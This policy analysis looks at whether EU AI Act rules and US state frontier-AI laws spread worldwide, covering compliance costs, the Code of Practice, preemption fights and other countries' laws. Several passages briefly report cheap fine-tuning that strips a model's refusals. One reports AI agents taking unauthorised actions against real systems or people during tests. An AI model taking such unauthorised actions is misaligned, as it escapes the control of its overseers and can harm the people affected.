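Almost all the cost of a frontier AI model goes into the first copy. A developer spends months, and often hundreds of millions of dollars, training the model on text, images and code. This produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. The developer then trains the model on much less data, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Finally, it puts the weights on servers, adds software that can check questions and answers, and sells access over the internet. A strict rule can apply at any of these stages, and the cost of a separate European version depends mostly on which stage the rule applies to.

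### What is expensive to split

By the earlier calculation, a firm sells one version everywhere if a second would cost more than the strict version loses in lax markets. Suppose training a second model would cost a developer $500 million, while applying a European rule on training data everywhere would cost it $30 million in sales outside Europe. The developer will train one model that follows the rule and sell it everywhere. If another rule requires a filter that checks every answer, running the filter outside Europe might cost $40 million and switching it off there perhaps $1 million, so the developer will use the filter only in Europe.

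Safety work inside the model should therefore spread worldwide, while companies should vary their reports, settings and release dates by market.

The first half of that prediction needs a qualification, because a developer can make two versions of a model by giving the same weights two different rounds of further training. If retraining, testing and running the second version cost only $20 million, and following a strict rule everywhere would lose the developer $30 million in sales elsewhere, it would make two versions. Retraining can be very cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Developers also sell less restrictive versions to valuable customers. In 2025 Anthropic announced models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. The prediction is therefore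 more reliable for what happens in the main training run than for behaviour that developers add afterwards.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based, must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Twelve developers have probably passed the 10²⁵ threshold, seven of them American and one European, according to a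 count by the research group Epoch AI cited in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026).

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has 12 commitments, ten of which apply only to the most capable models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Each company that signs the code writes a safety framework that states what levels of risk it will accept and how it will measure them. Before releasing a model, the company sends a report on its tests and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The company has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and 15 days to report one that seriously harms someone's health.

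The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict or recall them, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explains. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027, a year longer than new models, according to EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

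The maximum fine for a provider of these models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Nagrath quotes 7%, but that limit applies to banned uses of AI.) Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so 3% would be about $8.5 billion. Its AI business was expected to bring in $13 billion a year. Nagrath, who writes for a think tank critical of the Act, objects that a fine can depend on revenue from unrelated products. That is a reasonable complaint about proportion, but basing fines on total revenue also gives a large company more reason to comply than its European AI sales alone would.

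Nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) reported that the AI Office was expected to begin with widespread problems such as safety and security. As of late August, the office had not acted against any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in September that many of the issues that matter most to AI providers remained unclear.

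### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not listed.

Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, saying it would restrict innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to prove its compliance another way. In July 2026 it agreed to sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents this as a continuation of labelling work that Meta, his employer, began in February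 2024.

Signing has advantages even for a company that dislikes the Act. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, which makes its demands more predictable. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The list of signatories shows which companies want an easier relationship with the European regulator, but a company could sign and still treat customers elsewhere quite differently.

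### The dispute over divisibility

Researchers began to forecast the Act's effect abroad before it contained any rules for general-purpose models. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected de facto spread for some of the "high-risk" systems in the draft law, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought this would depend partly on what they call early forking. If complying requires a fundamental change early in development, a company that keeps a different version for other markets has to maintain two sets of technology, so it may prefer to sell the European version there too. They added that developers of general-purpose models might also follow European rules, because they would want products built on their models to comply by default.

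In the same year, Alex Engler expected a more limited effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on one worldwide network of users, so the company would find it hard to change them only for Europeans. But a firm that builds software to sort job applications already makes separate models for different jobs and languages, so it could follow the Act in Europe without doing so elsewhere. Engler also predicted that websites everywhere would tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, since the notice costs almost nothing.

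A frontier model partly resembles both of his examples. Customers everywhere share the weights, as LinkedIn's users share a network, but the company can adjust the software around the weights for each country. The current dispute is about whether the shared weights or the adjustable software matters more for the EU's rules.

The researcher Joel Christoph argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is divisible, meaning that a company can use the same trained model everywhere while varying its risk assessments and disclosures by market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his reasoning. A company can give European customers full documentation and other customers only the minimum. This costs little because the company has already paid for the model. Christoph contrasts this with the GDPR, for which he says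 firms rebuilt their data systems and then had no reason to keep a weaker version. The GDPR was more divisible than that, since many American websites gave Europeans stronger rights than they gave Americans. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a duty to reduce risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those changes early enough.

M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya, had reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, she argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model throughout, not to the products built with it. Making different models for different markets would be expensive, she says, so the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

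The two disagree less than it seems, because Christoph's exception covers the models that Iradukunda discusses. But "throughout" is too strong. The Code's examples of safety measures include some that change the model, such as filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse, and some that do not, such as filtering questions and answers and releasing the model to a few users first. A company chooses among them, so it can meet some of its duties with measures that are easy to confine to Europe.

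| What the company does | What a Europe-only version would involve | Where the cost rule predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Removes dangerous material from training data | A second main training run | Worldwide |
| Protects the weights from theft | Leaving copies elsewhere for thieves to take | Worldwide |
| Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests | Further training, testing and a second model to run | Usually worldwide |
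| Filters questions and answers | A setting that depends on the customer's location | Europe only, if the filter is costly |
| Delays a release or limits who can use it | A different date or list of customers | Europe only |
| Reports to the AI Office | Paperwork for one regulator | Europe only |

A company may not be able to satisfy the Act with a filter that covers only European customers. The Act requires developers to reduce risks to the EU, and somebody in Texas could use an unfiltered model to attack a hospital's computers in Lyon. If the AI Office took that view, a company would need the filter everywhere, even if switching it off outside Europe would cost little. That would support Iradukunda's conclusion for risks that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not for harms that occur only where the customer is.

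Siegmann and Anderljung thought that Chinese rules might spread through Chinese exports, and the effect of censorship rules did spread this way in the weights of an AI model. China requires public AI services to respect "core socialist values", and when DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, users abroad found that it avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The following month the American company Perplexity published a version that it had trained further to answer such questions, because it had customers who wanted the change.

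Regulators elsewhere could also use the safety reports that companies write for the EU. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a team preparing its first safety report under the Code, either for the AI Office alone or in a form that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use too. He recommends a standard summary that states which version of the model the company tested, what access the testers had and which dangers they looked for. Other regulators could then rely on the European report instead of ordering their own tests. But a company gains from a reusable report only if other regulators ask for one, so reuse depends on governments as well as on the market.

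Crum likewise concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance" than like Bradford's market mechanism. In experimentalist governance, regulators and others try out standards and revise them together.

### What developers publish

Leading developers publish their safety frameworks and model test results for readers everywhere. A company cannot easily limit a public document to European readers, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction that companies split disclosure by market. The AI Office also receives confidential details that the company can leave out of the public version, and EU law gives a Brazilian regulator no right to see them.

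Companies also began publishing these frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month in which 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. The Code came more than a year later and drew on what these companies were already doing. A legal duty can make publication more regular. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it took about three weeks to publish the model's safety document. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without one, saying the model was not at the frontier.

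In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). By then some American states had similar rules, so it is hard to say how much of what companies now publish is due to the EU.

The summaries of training data are better evidence of the Act's own influence, because the EU requires them and companies had rarely volunteered so much. Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab looked for them when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries and another 20 models that the lab thought should have had one. The lab graded 38 summaries, mostly at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No company named the websites it had collected data from, although the official template calls for this. OpenAI had put its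 summaries on a general help page about the Act, separate from its other model documents. It had one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lab accepts that the Act might not require a second if Sol is based on Luna.

Anyone in the world can read these summaries, so the Act has slightly increased what people outside Europe know. But companies seem to have done the minimum needed to satisfy a European regulator, as one would expect if they saw the summaries purely as a condition of selling in Europe.

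Labels on AI-generated content are a closer test, since a company can turn many of them on or off by country. Axios reports that Anthropic will watermark the text of future Claude models to comply with the Act. Readers will not notice the watermark, but software will be able to detect it. Developers usually create such marks by slightly changing how a model chooses words as it writes, without retraining it. Anthropic could therefore leave the watermark out for customers elsewhere, but a hidden mark costs little and those customers have little reason to object, so by the cost rule it should go worldwide.

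### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies have often kept AI products out of the EU while offering them elsewhere. Google offered its Bard chatbot in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator had raised questions. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the American and British public in July 2023 and to the EU in May 2024. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, and blamed the delay on the EU's digital competition law.

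In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, saying European regulation was too unpredictable. It published the weights of those models, but its licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there.

All of these decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Google and Apple had trouble with other laws. Companies may also launch in one region first because they lack staff or computing power. Still, the cases support the prediction about release dates. A company can delay its European launch until its lawyers are satisfied and earn money elsewhere in the meantime. The delay does not protect anyone outside Europe unless the company also changes the product.

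Companies also adjust what a product will do in different countries. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. After protests from several governments, X, the social network that offers Grok, put some limits on all users. It also said it would block images of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where they were illegal. The same model could then refuse a request in one country and accept it in another.

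### Companies that mention the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, has the broadest data on how companies respond to the Act. It found that 47% of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The Foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels effect but adds that the effect "is not yet broad-based".

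The percentages describe small groups. The Foundation looked at 2,973 companies, of which 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the Act, and 47% of the companies that cited it were based outside the EU. That makes roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the total, and about 34 of them were American. Whether 47% is high also depends on what share of all the companies in the data are based outside the EU.

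Hajdari writes that nearly half the companies that cite the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The location of their headquarters doesn't establish this, because the Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU, as Hajdari also explains. An American software company that sells to German hospitals, for example, has to obey the Act there. Information technology firms account for nearly 40% of the foreign companies that cite the Act, and many of them probably sell in Europe, so their references to it may simply reflect legal duties.

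A company can also cite a law without obeying it. The data come from public disclosures and company survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so they show what companies say about themselves. Foreign companies that cite the Act do better than European ones on measures such as having a strategy and board oversight. But only 12.4% of all the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and 72% do not assess their AI's impact, as Thomson Reuters reports from the same project.

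*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, interprets the data as a sign that the effect is returning. It argues that global companies may find it too complicated and legally risky to run a separate AI governance system for each market, but notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by making Europe-only versions of their products. Most companies in the data use AI rather than develop frontier models, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier developer trains its models.

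### Models that market access does not reach

The EU's threat to keep a model off its market has little force if the developer never intends to sell that model. The Act's duties depend mainly on a company placing a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. A developer could use its best model internally to write software or do research, and sell Europeans a weaker one. If it later sells the best model in the EU, the Code expects it to have assessed that model's risks during development, but the EU's market gives it no reason to do so if it never sells the model there.

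That matters partly because AI can harm people other than customers. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real systems or people during tests. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. A safeguard that begins when a model goes on sale would come too late to prevent accidents like these.

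Publishing a model's weights also weakens the leverage that market access gives regulators, because anyone can download the weights, run them on a computer in any country and train away the model's refusals. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that open-source models are exempt from the Act's documentation duties only if they do not pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer excludes Europe from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the developer's duties. These rules protect the European market, but regulators cannot use them to recall copies that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

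Some developers also have few European sales to lose. In figures Nagrath cites, Chinese chatbots had 0.03% of Europe's chatbot market, while American ones had more than 95%. Among German companies that use AI, 2% relied on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen. Nagrath concludes that the Act burdens American companies and leaves their Chinese rivals free to spend more on research. These figures leave out people who run the models on their own computers, but people who download free weights pay the developer nothing, so the EU could not threaten much revenue from them.

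The Dublin researchers found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. They mention reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparable to the larger American models. If so, a developer can come close to the frontier while having little to gain in Europe, and therefore hardly any commercial reason to follow EU rules at home.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Developers that do need the European market also compete with each other, and this can lower their own standards. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the development of a more capable model if it could not make the model safe enough. The company dropped that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic did not promise to pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

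Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the old commitment, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving its safeguards. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

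Companies have an interest in blaming competitors for decisions that also suit them. The difficulty of testing models might have led Anthropic to revise its policy even without rivals. But its main argument, that stopping alone would be expensive and would not prevent the harm, is the one predicted by the theory of a race to the bottom. Anthropic's explanation is more believable because it had built much of its reputation on caution and could expect criticism for the change.

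A company also cannot pause a training run only for Europe, so it would lose sales everywhere and perhaps its place among the leading developers. Those losses could easily exceed what it earns in the EU. If EU law required such a pause, the company would have good reason to leave the European market or lobby to weaken the rule.

EU law did not prevent the change, although Anthropic had signed the Code and the Act's duties had applied for six months. The Code lets signatories go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which comes close to a duty to pause. But each company writes its own definition of "acceptable", and the AI Office could not enforce the rule until August 2026. If the office lets one company loosen its definition because a rival has a looser one, the others will have a reason to ask for the same.

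## Whether strict AI laws are spreading to other governments

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it. A law is harder to undo than a voluntary promise, and three American states now require other parts of the companies' safety policies by law.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. When a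 company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its findings on these risks. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

Little of this wording came from the EU. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two regimes' incident rules that found no direct counterpart in EU law for "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident." California had earlier considered a stricter bill of its own, SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more disclosure and incident reporting. California's safety plans do resemble those in the EU's Code of Practice,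 but mainly because both drew on what the leading developers were already publishing.

New York copied California much more directly, and the copying made its law weaker. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with California's. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and set up an office to supervise developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

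If California had passed nothing, Hochul might have signed a stricter law, or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed a California bill in 2024. An existing law helps a cautious governor sign a similar one because companies have already accepted its terms. Companies can also point to it when a legislature wants stricter rules.

Illinois then went further than either with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. This is close to what Newsom had rejected. The benefits of these audits are hard to confine to one state, since a developer normally has one safety plan for the whole company. If an auditor working under the Illinois law finds that a company ignores its plan, customers in Ohio benefit from that finding too.

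Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, which used California's training threshold, revenue test and 15-day deadline and cleared a House committee without dissent. But on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill went no further. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

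The shared numbers show that legislators were reading each other's bills, but they aren't evidence of the market pressure Vogel described, in which a state's exporters ask for the rule. Utah has no frontier developer that had adapted to California's law and wanted its local rivals to do the same.

### Whether developers could leave California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Some of SB 53's duties are production standards, which the state can enforce most easily when the work happens in California. These include disclosing what a company does with models it never sells and protecting employees who report dangers. A developer that moved its operations to Texas could argue that California no longer had authority over its internal models. It would still have to publish a safety report for any model it offered to Californians, and withholding a model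 would mean giving up nearly 40 million potential customers.

Some companies do move their headquarters. Elon Musk moved Tesla's to Texas in 2021, and in 2024 he announced that he would move SpaceX's there too. But Tesla still builds cars in California, and an AI company that moved its headquarters but kept its engineers in San Francisco would gain little.

If SB 53 cost a developer $20 million a year and moving cost $600 million in new offices and lost staff, the developer would stay, because ten years of compliance would cost only $200 million. A rule that delayed each new model by two months might cost it $300 million a year, and moving would then pay for itself in two years. California can therefore impose fairly cheap duties on its developers with little risk of losing them, but a duty to pause might drive them away. New York relies less on where developers are based, because its law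 covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state.

### What the developers asked for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. The company already published most of what the bill required, so the law would add little to its burden and would make rivals that disclosed less publish similar information. Under the theory, firms that have already adapted to a strict rule should behave this way.

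OpenAI's conduct fits the theory less well. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This looks like the fourth step of the chain, since an American company was asking its own state to accept the European rule. But OpenAI was trying to avoid a second set of duties, and it did not ask California to demand more of anyone. When New York's law followed, both companies welcomed it and called for federal legislation. Meanwhile OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York bill, when he ran for Congress.

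In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, a change from March 2025, when it proposed voluntary cooperation with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. But a company may want a national rule to make its rivals meet the standard it already meets, or to stop dealing with a separate law in every state.

The second reason is common in the industry. Policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) said that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for federal standards that would displace state law. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in June 2025, wrote that a federal transparency standard could supersede state ones. A company's support for national rules is therefore weak evidence of how strict it wants them to be. A better test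 is whether it would accept a federal law that let states go further.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Suppose Congress required annual audits. States could demand more if the law set a minimum standard, as California can under its Clean Air Act waivers, but not if it set a maximum.

| What the state requires | Without a federal law | With a federal floor | With a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
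| An audit every six months | Every six months | Every six months | Every year |
| An audit every two years | Every two years | Every year | Every year |
| No audit | None | Every year | Every year |

For a developer that works across the country, the difference is larger than the table suggests. Under a federal floor, a company with a single safety plan would follow the strictest state's timetable everywhere, so any state could raise the standard for the whole country. A federal ceiling would prevent states from doing this. A federal law that displaced state rules without replacing them would be even worse for safety, because no audits would be compulsory anywhere.

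The first federal attempts at preemption were of that last kind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, writing in a framework that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

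An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this campaign had some effect. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that resembled the EU's rules for high-risk uses. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mostly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's objection that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado businesses had also disliked the old law, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

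Congress then produced a stricter proposal that borrowed heavily from the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It used California's $500 million revenue test and its definition of a catastrophe. It also required audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites the law firm DLA Piper's view that these provisions appear to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. Congress had similarly followed California when it tightened exhaust limits in 1990.

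In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies develop models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Fiefia told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and was one of 203 state legislators, from 42 states, who signed a letter opposing the freeze.

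Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into several bills, and introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act in July. It went beyond all the state laws in one respect, by creating a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for defying the order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). But it still barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover nearly everything in the three state laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the laws would be "federalized".

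On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not yet agreed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Politico, that Trahan may go ahead without him. They add that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

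At the start of December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state laws. The leading bill in Congress would protect the stricter ones, but it is not very close to passing. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required. They would also need Trump's signature, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

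The industry fairly objects that a floor leaves the patchwork in place. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave Keith's panel the example of online safety laws that require sites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may use to do so. His association estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

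The conflicts so far are small for frontier developers. A company can meet both a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours. But someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, if a state required less frequent audits but a more independent auditor, a court might have to decide whether its law was stricter or weaker than the federal one.

### Twenty governments without a frontier developer

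Governments outside the United States and China have to regulate frontier models that companies build abroad. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on four subjects: assessing a model's large-scale risks, testing it, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty had something in at least three of these areas, which suggests that many governments now address the subject, but legal duties have not spread widely. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed. Of 20 binding instruments, 15 never defined general-purpose AI, so they applied to it only through older rules about banks, courts or online services.

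The gap is clearest in rules on testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 such provisions, of which six were binding. Companies could usually test their own systems, and most of the texts named a kind of test without saying what would count as failing. Eleven of the jurisdictions had a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on the results. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that developers choose to give it and has no legal power to require changes.

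Rules on incident reporting are even weaker. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, and none outside the EU had a binding duty for model developers. India requires organisations to report some cyber incidents within six hours, including attacks that use AI, but that rule would probably not apply if a model deceived its testers and no computer was breached.

The 22% figure has weaknesses. Schwab and colleagues chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so they don't represent the world, and the categories come partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. Counting texts also doesn't measure how officials behave. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

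The bills are better evidence of who copied whom, which the mapping also does not show. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place binding duties on AI providers, but none had passed by July. Two Chilean experts expected Chile's bill to stall. One of them described the government's text as closely modelled on the AI Act and said that universities, companies and campaigners had opposed it. The government that took office in March 2026 has not pushed for it.

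Some governments have borrowed only parts of the EU's AI Act. The African Union's 2024 strategy shares some of the Act's language, but Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, show that it sorts risks differently. It has separate categories for environmental damage and for threats to African values, partly because of the continent's experience with foreign mining and oil companies. One of Nigeria's earlier bills included risk assessments but left out the AI Act's levels of risk. Okolo and Raji report that critics raise the same objection to copying the AI Act as to copying the GDPR. A government that copied the AI Act in full would have to supervise models that it may have no staff to test.

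### South Korea's law

South Korea is the main exception. Its general AI law, passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models, trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the government. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in their sample, apart from the EU, that has independently imposed binding duties on the providers of such models.

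South Korea's law combines ideas from the EU and the United States. Its category of "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as health care and hiring, resembles the EU's high-risk category. Its training threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, the figure that President Biden's 2023 order used and California later adopted. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, so a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations falls under the EU's stricter duties but not South Korea's.

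It is also much milder than the AI Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a company like Google, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The law has no channel for reporting serious AI incidents, although officials were consulting on a rule that might create part of one, and it does not name biological weapons or loss of control.

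Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the Korean law requires developers to test their models. They say in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty to do so, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the Korean law as binding and applicable to developers. The inconsistency is probably because Article 30 tells companies to make an effort to get high-impact AI certified before they offer it, so a company that tried and failed would still have complied.

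Korean exporters do not seem to have pushed for the law. Start-ups mostly complained that they were unprepared for it, and much of the text is about promoting the industry. The government wanted both to support AI and to reassure the public, and it found useful examples in Europe and America.

### What a product-safety law passes on

Governments that copy the AI Act may also copy its weaknesses. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market, and wrote it much like a law on the safety of machines or toys. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that this approach limits what the Act can achieve abroad, even if other countries copy it.

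Product-safety law treats a risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, which works reasonably well for a lift that might fall. Almada and Radu object that some rights violations can't sensibly be quantified, and that others build up from many small harms. Suppose a hiring system makes each application from a certain district 2% less likely to succeed. No single rejection is a serious injury, but over thousands of decisions people from that district have noticeably worse chances. A company could meet every technical requirement and still overlook this harm.

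They still expected a limited Brussels effect, mainly for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, because so many developers build on the same few models. They worried that people elsewhere would take compliance with the Act as proof that a system respected their rights. Other countries could avoid this problem, since most of their parliaments can legislate on rights directly. Countries without their own technical experts might adopt the EU's text anyway.

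Almada and Radu wrote in February 2024, before the EU had adopted the Act, and only part of their argument has been tested since. Legislatures have indeed taken more from the high-risk rules than from those on general-purpose models. According to Schwab and colleagues, none of the other legislatures they studied adopted the EU's general-purpose category by name. But most of the laws that follow the high-risk model are still drafts, so the side effect has had little chance to occur. The objection is also weaker for frontier models. Before a model goes on sale, testers can measure whether it can help someone make a nerve agent, which is much closer to an ordinary safety question than whether a hiring system is fair.

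### The EU's delay and the competition for investment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI inside products that already had safety rules, such as toys. Days before the first date, an EU amendment postponed it to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. The EU did this because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and because it wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses.

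The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, but the amendment removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on every developer.

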